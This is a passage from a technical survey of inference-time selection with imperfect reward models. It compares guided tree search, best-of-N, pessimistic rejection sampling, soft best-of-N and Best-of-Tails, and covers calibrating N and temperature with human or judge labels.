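To find the cause, they completed candidate prefixes several times and counted a prefix as viable if any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the outcome value model, the policy had written viable prefixes at some step and the search had dropped them all. The other failures came from steps where the policy wrote no viable prefix.

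The comparison favours guided search in that it sampled about eight times as many steps for each solution it returned. But repeated sampling has an advantage in coverage because its solutions are independent, so they vary more than the survivors of a beam search, which often share their early steps. The extra coverage is fully useful only where a program can check every solution, as in theorem proving.

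Cinquin and colleagues tested single answers on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and its matching process reward model. Best-of-8 using the last step's score averaged 72.7%. Beam search reached at most 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. Neither differed significantly from best-of-8, although both generated considerably more text. A greedy search did no better with 20 candidates per step (71.2%) than with six (71.6%).

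They also found that the correlation between step scores and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. They attribute this to the reward model scoring early steps poorly, but the correlation would be lower at early steps even with a good reward model, because more of the solution is still unwritten. The greedy search's failure to benefit from more candidates is more convincing evidence for their explanation. The study covers only one pair of models, and Park and colleagues' results with the same reward model varied between policies.

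### The same fault in games and robot control

With a language model, it's hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the scores or from the set of candidates. Some reinforcement-learning experiments avoid this problem by using a simulator that shows exactly what follows each action, so only the value function, which estimates future reward from a given state, can be wrong.

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, used such a simulator to add tree search to agents that had already learned to play Atari games. The search lowered scores in many games, sometimes to the level of random play, even though looking further ahead should have helped. Looking one step ahead did the most harm. During training, the agents had mostly taken their preferred actions, so their value estimates were poor for the states that other actions led to. The search relied on these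 poor estimates because it examined all those states and chose the action with the highest estimate. In the game Breakout, a one-step search chose the same action as the original agent in only 18% of states.

Their correction lowers the estimate for any branch that starts with an action the agent would not normally take. Let $k$ be the number of possible actions, $d$ the depth of the search and $\gamma$ the factor by which each step discounts future reward. Let $\sigma_o$ be the standard deviation of the value error after the agent's usual action and $\sigma_e$ the larger one after other actions. The penalty is approximately

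$$\gamma^d\left[\sqrt{2\log k}\,\big(\sigma_e\sqrt{d} - \sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\big) - \frac{\sigma_e - \sigma_o}{2}\right].$$

The main term comes from the optimizer's curse. A search to depth $d$ compares about $k^d$ estimates, and if the options are equally good, the highest estimate exceeds their true value by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 d \log k}$. This bias is larger on unfamiliar branches, and the penalty removes the difference. With four actions, a depth of 2, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\sigma_o = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 2$, the search takes an unfamiliar branch only if its estimate is at least about 2.5 points higher than that of the usual branch.

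Hallak and colleagues estimate the two standard deviations without new training. They take the Bellman error, the difference between an action's value estimate and the estimate obtained by looking one step ahead, and divide it by $\sqrt{2}$.

With the correction, scores rose with search depth, and in several games a four-step search more than doubled the original agent's score. However, the penalty included a tuned multiplier, so the results support penalizing unfamiliar branches more clearly than the exact formula.

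Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem in experiments with simulated robots. In the method they started from, MR.Q, a trained policy network chooses the actions. When a three-step search chose them instead, the average normalized score fell from 1.46 to 0.67 on one group of tasks and from 0.84 to 0.65 on another, but rose from 0.31 to 0.38 on a third group, which used humanoid robots with hands. MR.Q predicted the next state about as accurately as TD-MPC2, a method that usually benefits from search, so poor predictions couldn't explain the drops in score.

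The search chose the robot's actions and so changed the training data, but the value function was still trained as if the policy network would choose the next action. The network often chose an action that the data no longer covered, and the value function overestimated it. Prefix B had the opposite problem, because its value under sampling was too low for a search. A perfect search raises the true value of a prefix, but a search that relies on an imperfect value function also favours prefixes whose scores are too high. Which effect is larger depends on the quality of the scores.

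Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and used their lowest estimate, both in training and during the search. The three scores became 1.54, 0.81 and 0.58, but the second was still slightly below the 0.84 that MR.Q reached without search. With two value functions instead of ten, the first score fell by 0.63.

For language models, BayesianPRM applies a similar penalty by giving more weight to its lowest-scoring heads. The Atari penalty would need more adaptation to work with language models. An Atari search tries every action, including ones the agent would never take, while a language-model search samples its next steps from the policy. Each step is therefore closer to the reward model's training data, but a prefix kept through ten rounds of selection may still be unlike anything in that data. A developer could measure score errors separately for prefixes from ordinary samples and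 prefixes kept by a search, then penalize the second group more.

### Training the scores on what the search produces

The most direct remedy is to label prefixes by the success of the search:

1. Run the search on training problems and save a sample of the prefixes it kept and the ones it dropped.
2. Finish each saved prefix several times with the search.
3. Label it with the share of these searches that reach a correct answer.
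4. Retrain the reward model, then repeat with the new scores.

The dropped prefixes matter because labels on survivors alone can't show which good prefixes the search undervalues.

This takes a lot of computation, because a search that samples eight next steps for every one it keeps generates about eight times as much text as an ordinary rollout. Generating Park and colleagues' 640,000 completions with such a search would take about as much computation as generating 5 million ordinary rollouts. Chang and colleagues considered using a search to compute every training target but rejected the idea because, with their default settings, it would have multiplied the number of searches by 256.

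Training a value function with search can work when the search takes little compute. Hallak and colleagues also trained Atari agents from scratch with a search choosing every action, so the value function learned from the states that the search visited. After two days of training on the same hardware, agents with a four-step search scored higher than those with a one-step search in all five games reported, for example 17,929 against 2,093 in Asteroids.

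There is much less evidence for language models. Joo and Klabjan describe one method, ReST-MCTS*, that alternates between guided search and updates to the policy and value model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search*, retrained a reward model over two rounds on samples from the current policy, favouring high-scoring solutions, both right and wrong. Best-of-10 accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 64.8% after the first round to 65.4% after the second, a gain of only three problems. The samples were ordinary complete solutions, so the experiment is closer to refitting for best-of-N than to learning a prefix's value under search.

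Their tree search beat best-of-100 on all four benchmarks, by 1.8 to 4.0 points. But it estimated a prefix's value by completing it and scoring the finished solutions, so it did not depend on direct scores for unfinished text. The framework also included a calculator and factored in how often the completions agreed on an answer, either of which could explain part of the gain.

### Keeping a wider range of prefixes

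A developer who can't retrain the reward model can make the search depend less on the model's ranking. Yu and colleagues sampled prefixes with probability proportional to $e^{v/T}$, where $v$ is the prefix's score and $T$ is a temperature. They measured how often the search kept at least one viable prefix when one was available. For DeepSeekMath with the outcome value model, a temperature of 10 raised this rate by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on Level 5 problems when training had excluded that level.

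At that temperature the choice is almost uniform. The scores estimate probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1, and a prefix with a score of 1 is only $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0. So picking eight of 64 prefixes nearly at random kept a viable one more often than picking the top eight. This is a bad result for the scores, but it doesn't show that a random search would solve more problems. The test counts a prefix as viable even if only one in 16 completions from it succeeds, and a random choice is likely to include a few such prefixes.

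Joo and Klabjan keep the scores but penalize similarity. From a set of candidates they choose the $m$ prefixes that maximize

$$\sum_{i} s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}},$$

where the sums run over the chosen prefixes, $s_i$ is a score, $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes in the reward model's internal representation, from 0 to 1, and $B$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the search keeps two prefixes and $B = 0.5$. Two nearly identical prefixes with scores of 0.90 and 0.88 have a total of $1.78 - 0.5\sqrt{4} = 0.78$. Replacing the second with an unrelated prefix that scores 0.70 gives $1.60 - 0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.89$, so the search keeps the more varied pair.

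Besides encouraging variety, the penalty accounts for possible score errors. If similar prefixes have similar score errors, and $B$ correctly limits the size and roughness of those errors, the penalty equals the largest total error that the chosen set could contain. Developers seldom know $B$, so Joo and Klabjan estimate it from how much the step scores vary within a solution, which they acknowledge is a heuristic.

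They tested the method with a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. The percentages are accuracies on MATH-500:

| Policy and budget | Best-of-N | Beam search on scores alone | Beam search with similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, $N = 16$ | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, $N = 64$ | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, $N = 16$ | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, $N = 64$ | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

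The penalty improved beam search in all four cases, by 0.6 to 4.4 points, and added less than 1% to the running time. Joo and Klabjan's headline figure, an average improvement of 17% to 35%, is less informative because it averages relative gains and includes two sets of 30 competition problems, on which an increase from 4.4% to 8.9% means fewer than two more problems solved.

### Scoring later, or only at the end

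A search can also complete each prefix before scoring it. Yu and colleagues completed every prefix once, scored the finished solution with the outcome value model, and combined this score with the prefix's own. On MATH, using only the finished solution's score worked best, raising the rate of keeping a viable prefix by 1.7 points, while weighting the two scores equally lowered it by 0.8 points. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that searches guided by pre-trained process reward models are much less efficient than searches that estimate values from completions. Monte Carlo tree search, which used only scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree searches that Cinquin and colleagues tested.

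A search can also return to an earlier prefix, so it can recover from a bad score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) analyses this kind of backtracking in a formal model of sampling guided by imperfect scores.

If a search completes every candidate for a 20-step solution, with 64 candidates at each step, the candidate steps and their completions contain about as much text as 670 full solutions. Best-of-N could instead generate 670 independent attempts and score each of them once, so a developer should compare the search with that baseline before adopting it.

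## Choosing N and limiting selection when the reward model stays fixed

When the reward model stays fixed, a developer can still control how strongly the system selects on the model's scores. The simplest way is to change $N$, and the best $N$ can be small even when the reward model's errors are very rare.

### A rare error at the top of the scale

The earlier reward model gives its highest score to a flawed response that turns up, on average, once in 1,000 samples. Best-of-N therefore returns such a response with probability $1 - 0.999^N$. If flawed responses have a true quality of 0, the quality of the others is uniform between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores those others perfectly, the output has an average quality of $0.999^N \times N/(N+1)$.

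| | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=31$ | $N=256$ | $N=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning a flawed response | 0.1% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 23% | 63% |
| Average quality | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.37 |

On random pairs, this reward model still picks the better response 99.8% of the time, because it errs only when one of the two is flawed. Labelling 20 ordinary samples gives a 2% chance of finding the flaw, while labelling the winners of 20 best-of-256 batches raises that to over 99%, if the flaw is equally common on every prompt. Labelling some winners at a larger $N$ than the system will use therefore helps to find rare flaws.

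Quality peaks near $N = 1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the share of flawed responses. This gives about 31 for a flaw that occurs once in 1,000 samples and about 10 for one that occurs once in 100.

### Reward error and coverage

Huang and colleagues study how close a selection method can come to a better policy $\pi^*$ when the reward model is imperfect. True rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the method's regret is the average true reward of $\pi^*$ minus that of the selected outputs. Besides the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary samples, $\varepsilon^2$, their theory uses a coverage coefficient, which differs from the chance that a batch contains a correct response. The coefficient measures how much more often $\pi^*$ writes its own typical responses than the reference policy does:

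$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

A high coefficient $C$ means poor coverage. For example, if one in 50 samples from the reference policy is correct, and $\pi^*$ is that policy restricted to correct answers, then $C = 50$.

No selection method can always do well when $C\varepsilon^2$ is large. For any method, Huang and colleagues construct a case where the regret is at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. All the reward model's error may fall on the $1/C$ of responses that $\pi^*$ favours, where the typical error is then $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and no method can detect this from the scores alone. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$ and $C = 50$, the lower bound is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

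For best-of-N with a large enough batch, they prove that

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{R_{\max}\, C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\lesssim$ omits constant factors. The fraction is the loss from drawing too few samples, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The square root is the loss from reward errors, and it grows with $N$. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any response by at most $N$, so the mean squared error on selected outputs can reach $N\varepsilon^2$. In the rare-error case, $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$ and the bound on the average error at $N = 256$ is 0.51, while the actual average error is 0.23.

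Balancing the two losses gives a regret proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the lower bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$. If a new reward model cut $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee for best-of-N would improve by a factor of only about 100. A better proof can't close this gap, because for every $N$ Huang and colleagues construct a case with a small $C$ where the regret is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. They also construct cases where the regret grows like $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, by placing errors on responses so rare that only large batches contain them. These are worst cases, and a particular reward model may have no such errors.

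Best-of-N does better when the largest ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is close to the average ratio $C$. Suppose the ratio is 2 for 99.9% of responses sampled from $\pi^*$ and 10,000 for the rest. Then $C$ is about 12, but best-of-N has a weak guarantee because the largest ratio is so much higher. When answers are either right or wrong, $\pi^*$ can be the reference policy restricted to correct answers. The ratio is then the same for every correct answer, and best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ comes close to the lower bound.

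### Pessimistic rejection sampling

In best-of-N, $N$ determines both how many responses the system examines and how strongly it trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues separate these roles in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It approximates the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{\beta}{2}(C_\pi - 1),$$

where $C_\pi$ is the coverage coefficient of the output policy itself. The penalty equals $\beta$ times the $\chi^2$ divergence from the reference policy, as they define it. It is pessimistic because hidden reward errors could cost the policy up to $\sqrt{C_\pi\varepsilon^2}$, and the penalty keeps $C_\pi$ low.

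The solution multiplies each reference probability by $\max(0, (r-\theta)/\beta)$, where $\theta$ is a threshold that makes the weights average 1. To sample from it, the system does the following:

1. Draw $N$ responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\theta$ at which the batch's weights average 1.
3. Compute the largest possible weight, $W = (R_{\max} - \theta)/\beta$.
4. Draw responses one at a time, accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by $W$, and return the first one accepted.
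5. If $N$ draws produce no acceptance, return one more ordinary sample.

In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the original batch in step 4 and fell back on best-of-N in step 5.

Suppose five responses have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The threshold is 0.65, so the responses scoring 0.8 and 1.0 get weights of 1.5 and 3.5, and the others get 0. The method returns the top response 70% of the time and the second-best 30%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the threshold falls to 0.1 and the top response's share falls to 36%.

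The pessimistic method's weights grow linearly with the score, so rejection sampling needs on the order of $R_{\max}/\beta$ draws, times a logarithmic factor. With a KL penalty, the weights grow exponentially, and rejection sampling can need about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ draws. When $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $R_{\max}/\beta$ is 10 and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ is about 22,000.

With $\beta$ near $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C}$, the method's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ increases. Quality can still fall as $N$ grows if it starts out better than the guarantee. Developers seldom know $\varepsilon$ or $C$, so they have to tune $\beta$.

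Huang and colleagues tested the method with the language model Phi-3-Mini at $N = 8{,}192$. Each cell gives the percentage lift in accuracy over single samples, with the pessimistic method first and best-of-N second:

| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ARMO-RM (about 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
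| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic method scored higher in eight of the twelve comparisons, but only the GSM8K difference with OASST clearly exceeds the reported uncertainty, which is about 1 point on GSM8K, 4 on MATH and 5 to 6 on MMLU. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best $\beta$ but left best-of-N at a very large $N$. The results are therefore better evidence that the method protects against an excessive $N$ than that it improves on best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$. Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because all three tasks have right-or-wrong answers, and their theory predicts that tuned best-of-N will do well on such tasks.

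### Measuring success by win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, by Ved Sriraman and Adam Block, reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. Block is an author of both papers. Because reward models learn from comparisons, Sriraman and Block measure success by the win rate against a sample from the reference model instead of by expected true reward. They measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, the share of random pairs of responses on which it disagrees with the true reward about the winner. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement.

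They also replace the coverage coefficient with the excess mass,

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\max\left(0, \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - M\right)\right].$$

This is the share of $\pi^*$ that a policy can't reproduce if it multiplies each reference probability by at most $M$. For the earlier $\pi^*$ with a largest ratio of 10,000, $\mathcal{E}_{32}$ is only 0.1%.

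With $L = \log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})$, best-of-N loses at most about $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}L + \mathcal{E}_{N/L}$ in win rate compared with $\pi^*$. Any selection method has cases where it loses at least on the order of $\min_M (M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M)$. By this measure, best-of-N with the right $N$ is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
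|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Expected true reward | Win rate against a reference sample |
| Reward model error | Mean squared difference | Share of pairs with the wrong winner |
| Distance to $\pi^*$ | Average probability ratio, $C$ | Excess mass above a ratio of $M$ |
| Best-of-N with the best $N$ | Can be far from optimal | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with too large an $N$ | Quality can fall | Quality can fall |

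The two results are compatible because a rare response can greatly affect expected reward while barely affecting win rate. Suppose an advertiser's usual best slogan beats 99% of reference samples and has a reward of 1, while a slogan that beats 99.99% of them has a reward of 100. Returning the usual slogan loses 99% of the possible reward but only about one percentage point of win rate. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare, valuable responses of this kind.

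A small squared error also doesn't guarantee a small pairwise error, or vice versa. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response wins each pair. Conversely, if 80% of responses are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores barely affect the squared error but can put at least 16% of all pairs in the wrong order. Sriraman and Block also show that, if true rewards can be arbitrarily large, a small pairwise error doesn't limit the loss of expected reward.

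When answers are either right or wrong, a difference in win rate is half the difference in accuracy. The disagreement between the two theories then disappears, and tuned best-of-N is close to optimal under both.

To prevent quality from falling at large $N$, Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule than the pessimistic sampler. It draws $N$ responses, ranks them by score, and returns one at random from the top $\lceil N/M \rceil$. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $M = 20$, it picks one of the top 50. If $N$ is no larger than $M$, the rule is ordinary best-of-N. The rule's win-rate loss is at most about $\mathcal{E}_M + M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + 1/N$, so drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee.

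They prove that the pessimistic sampler's win-rate loss can be arbitrarily many times larger than this rule's, even with the best $\beta$. But they report no experiments, and $M$ needs tuning just as $N$ does. They expect best-of-N to remain dominant where developers don't need protection against a large $N$. The measure should depend on the use, with win rate for a chatbot that people judge by comparison and expected reward for a search for rare discoveries.

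### Soft best-of-N and hedging

Soft best-of-N draws $N$ responses and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$. A temperature $T$ near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very high temperature gives an ordinary sample. With the five scores above and $T = 0.2$, the top response has a 64% chance and the runner-up 23%. As $N$ grows, the output distribution approaches the KL-regularized policy with $\beta = T$.

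The rare-error case allows a direct comparison, with each rule at its best setting:

| Rule | Best setting | Chance of a flawed response | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | $N = 31$ | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| Soft best-of-N, large $N$ | $T = 0.03$ | 3.2% | 0.94 |
| Pessimistic rejection sampling, large $N$ | $\beta = 0.003$ | 2.6% | 0.95 |
| Random choice from the top $N/M$, large $N$ | $M = 22$ | 2.2% | 0.96 |

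At $N = 1{,}000$, the last three rules keep these values while best-of-N falls to 0.37. The best settings differ only slightly, and their order depends on the example. In this example, all the flawed responses share the top score, which favours a rule that treats the whole top 5% equally.

Khalaf and colleagues call this kind of restraint hedging, and their HedgeTune algorithm chooses the setting from a scored and labelled pool of responses. It first converts each score to a calibrated reward $u$. For best-of-N, HedgeTune looks for the $N$ at which the average label stops rising:

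$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0,$$

where $q(u)$ is the average label at rank $u$. For soft best-of-N, it looks for the temperature at which $q(u)$ and $u$ have zero covariance among the selected outputs. At that point a higher rank no longer goes with higher quality, so selecting harder would bring no further gain.

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that average quality has at most one turning point as $N$ grows is false as stated. Suppose quality is 1 for responses with ranks below 0.37 or between 0.905 and 0.99, and 0 for all others. Average quality is then 0.46, 0.28, 0.68 and 0.13 at $N = 1$, 3, 20 and 200, so it falls, rises and falls again. The proof applies a result for fixed functions to a function that changes with $N$. Because a root-finder could stop at a low point or a minor peak, developers should plot the whole curve from the labelled pool before accepting the root-finder's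 answer.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the true reward fall as the score rose within the top 5%. With a tuned temperature, soft best-of-N gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around $N = 50$. They also trained small, 44-million-parameter reward models on preferences from a larger one, flipping a quarter of the labels in some runs. Where over-optimization appeared, tuning the temperature or $N$ recovered the peak reward. Where selecting by the small model's scores consistently lowered the larger model's scores, the best setting was to ignore the small model and return an ordinary sample.

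They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds 1, and uses the total as the batch size. When the scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. A single setting, the Poisson mean, therefore replaces $N$ and $T$.

### Best-of-Tails

The best amount of selection can differ from prompt to prompt, which a single tuned setting ignores. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection rule to how many of a prompt's responses score near the maximum. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the share of responses within $u$ of the top is about $u^{1/\kappa}$. With $\kappa = 4$, 32% of responses score above 0.99, but with $\kappa = 1$ only 1% do. Hsu and colleagues call a large $\kappa$ a heavy tail. The method has four steps:

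1. Draw and score $N$ responses, and sort the scores as $r_{(1)} \ge r_{(2)} \ge \dots$
2. Estimate $\kappa$ from the top $K$ scores with the Hill estimator, $\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^K \log\frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}$.
3. Set $\alpha = 1 + \hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa + \kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is a constant.
4. Pick a response with probability proportional to $[1 + (\alpha-1)r/T]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$.

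If the top four scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.90, and $K = 3$, then $\hat\kappa = 0.92$. With $\kappa_0 = 0.1$, this gives $\alpha = 1.90$. An $\alpha$ near 1 gives the exponential weights of soft best-of-N, while $\alpha = 2$ gives weights that rise linearly with the score.

Hsu and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and a set of general instructions, with $N$ up to 1,024. In their results, best-of-N and soft best-of-N eventually lost quality, while Best-of-Tails kept its gains and reached a higher peak than the linear rule. They present the linear rule as Huang and colleagues' method, but their version omits the threshold $\theta$. Without it, the rule can never choose the top response in the five-score example with more than 33% probability, compared with 70% for the original at $\beta = 0.1$. The early plateau they report for pessimism may therefore come from this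 omission.

Their theoretical case for caution under heavy tails is also weak, because it compares upper bounds that aren't equally tight. At $T = 0.1$ and large $\kappa$, they bound the loss that reward errors add under the exponential rule by $25\varepsilon/\kappa$, but a direct calculation gives about $1.1\varepsilon/\kappa$. With the corrected value, the exponential rule has the better guarantee unless $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.5, and a reward model with that much error is no more accurate than one that scores every response 0.5.

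A more basic limitation is that $\hat\kappa$ depends only on scores. The method treats two reward models alike if they produce the same set of scores for a batch, even if one ranks the best responses correctly and the other ranks them wrongly. As written, the method also fails on the rare-error case, because a response with the maximum score makes the estimate infinite. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is noisy when $N$ is below 50. With their choice of $K = \sqrt{N}$, its relative standard error is roughly 38% at $N = 49$ and 18% at $N = 1{,}024$.

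### When N or the policy changes

The labels for tuning should come from the deployed policy and cover the high-ranking responses that the rule will return.

| Method | What to tune, and on which labels | Larger $N$, same settings | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | $N$, on a labelled pool or labelled winners | Quality can keep falling | Redraw the quality curve |
| Pessimistic rejection sampling | $\beta$, on labelled outputs at several values | The guarantee still holds | Retune $\beta$, since $\varepsilon$ and $C$ both change |
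| Random choice from the top $N/M$ | $M$, on labelled top-ranked responses | Output settles on the top $1/M$ | Retune $M$ |
| Soft best-of-N | $T$ for the chosen $N$, on a scored and labelled pool | Output approaches the KL-regularized policy | Recompute the ranks and retune $T$ |
| Best-of-Tails | $T$ on labelled outputs; $\kappa_0$ from the median $\hat\kappa$, without labels | The tail estimate becomes steadier | $\hat\kappa$ adjusts itself; recheck $\kappa_0$ and $T$ |

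Retuning for a new policy can improve quality substantially. Suppose the new policy writes the flawed response once in 100 samples instead of once in 1,000. Best-of-31 now has an average quality of 0.71, while best-of-10 would have 0.82. The top-fraction rule gets 0.77 at its old setting of $M = 22$ and would get 0.87 at $M = 7$. The flawed responses still receive the highest score, so the developer can't detect the change from the scores of the selected outputs and needs new labels.

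## Applying the same calibration to human and automated raters

Tuning $N$ or a temperature requires reference labels, which often come from people or from a judge (a language model that rates outputs). These raters also make mistakes, and selecting outputs by their ratings can favour the ones they overrate, as happens with a reward model's scores. Whether the earlier calibration methods still work depends on what the rater is used for.

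### Three jobs for a rater

A rater can do any of the following:

- pick the output, by scoring or comparing the $N$ candidates
- grade an output that the system has already picked
- label the examples that train a reward model

A rater's mistake can affect one use of the scores and not another. If a rater adds one point to every answer to a question, every grade is a point too high, but the system still picks the same answer and the comparisons used for training don't change. If the rater adds the point only to confident-sounding answers, all three uses are affected, because the system picks those answers too often, grades them too highly and trains the reward model to prefer them. Random mistakes largely average out over many grades or training labels, but each pick depends on the particular mistakes in one set of scores.

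The earlier derivations assume a fixed scoring function. For a person or a judge, this means four things:

- The rater has one stable ordering of the responses to each prompt. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each response beats one of the others and loses to one, so all three have a calibrated reward of 0.5.
- Ties are rare. If four of 16 candidates get the top mark, the system has to choose among them at random. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, therefore recommends reporting tie rates along with how well a judge orders answers to the same prompt.
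- A response's score doesn't depend on which other candidates the rater sees. Otherwise, an average essay might get a 7 among weak essays and a 5 among strong ones.
- The rater makes mistakes on selected outputs at the same rate as on the calibration sample.

Choosing the rater and rating scale well can help with ordering, ties and context, but selecting with a fallible rater usually changes the error rate.

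### Ranking responses with human comparisons

A reward model can score 100 reference samples automatically, but a person would need 100 comparisons to rank one response against them. With 10 reference samples, the earlier 95% bound on the rank error is 0.43, and a response at the 90th percentile beats all 10 of them 35% of the time.

More comparisons reduce this sampling error but don't remove the effect of noise in the raters' choices. Suppose raters reverse the correct preference at random in 20% of comparisons. A response with calibrated reward $u$ then beats a random reference sample with probability

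$$w = 0.8u + 0.2(1-u) = 0.2 + 0.6u.$$

The best response wins only 80% of its comparisons, and the worst wins 20%. The win probabilities are therefore uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 instead of between 0 and 1, so the best-of-N formula fails if a developer substitutes $w$ for $u$. The weights $N w^{N-1}$ should average 1 over reference samples, but they average 0.68 at $N = 4$ and about one millionth at $N = 64$. Rescaling them to average 1 doesn't fix their relative sizes. At $N = 4$, the best response should get eight times the weight of a median one, but it gets only about four times as much.

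Random reversals shrink the differences between responses' win probabilities without changing their order, so ranking responses by win probability would recover $u$, but estimating these probabilities requires many comparisons per response. A more practical approach is to train a reward model on human comparisons from many prompts and rank responses by its scores, although this brings back the reward model's errors.

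### The optimizer's curse when a rater picks

The earlier model of the optimizer's curse, with normally distributed quality and noise, also applies to a rater who scores 16 essays and picks the highest-scoring one. If quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, so the winner's score averages $1.41 \times 1.77 \approx 2.5$ above the mean, but its true quality averages only 1.25 above the mean.

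Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, and $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the winner's score is too high by

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N.$$

One repair is shrinkage, which multiplies the winner's distance from the mean by $h^2$. Here it reduces that distance from 2.5 to 1.25. A developer can estimate $h^2$ by having two raters score the same responses independently, since the correlation between their scores equals $h^2$ if their errors are unrelated.

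Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change which candidate wins, but the factors differ if some candidates have more ratings than others. Suppose essay A has a single rating of 2.5, while essay B has four independent ratings that average 2.0. The noise variance of B's average is 0.25, so its $h^2$ is 0.8. After shrinkage, A scores 1.25 and B scores 1.6, so B is the better choice.

A second rater can also correct the estimate, even when $h^2$ is unknown. If this rater scores only the winner, with independent noise, the new score averages 1.25. If the second rater scores all 16 essays and the system picks by the average of the two scores, the winner's true quality rises to 1.44. But because the system used that average to pick the winner, the winner's average score is again too high, at 2.16.

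Both repairs fail if the raters share an error. Suppose both raters favor confident prose, and this preference accounts for half of the noise variance. The winner's score of 2.5 then consists of 1.25 from quality, 0.62 from the shared error and 0.62 from the first rater's own error. The second rater gives the winner 1.87, which is still 0.62 too high. Shrinkage gives the same result, because the raters' scores correlate at 0.75 and $0.75 \times 2.5 \approx 1.87$. Neither method can distinguish the shared error from quality, so detecting it requires a reference label without that error.

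### When the judge accepts everything

Many judges accept or reject each answer instead of scoring it. Suppose 30% of a policy's samples are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It accepts $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 41\%$ of the policy's samples, and $0.27/0.41 \approx 66\%$ of those are correct. The system draws $N$ samples and returns a random accepted one, or a random rejected one if the judge accepts none.

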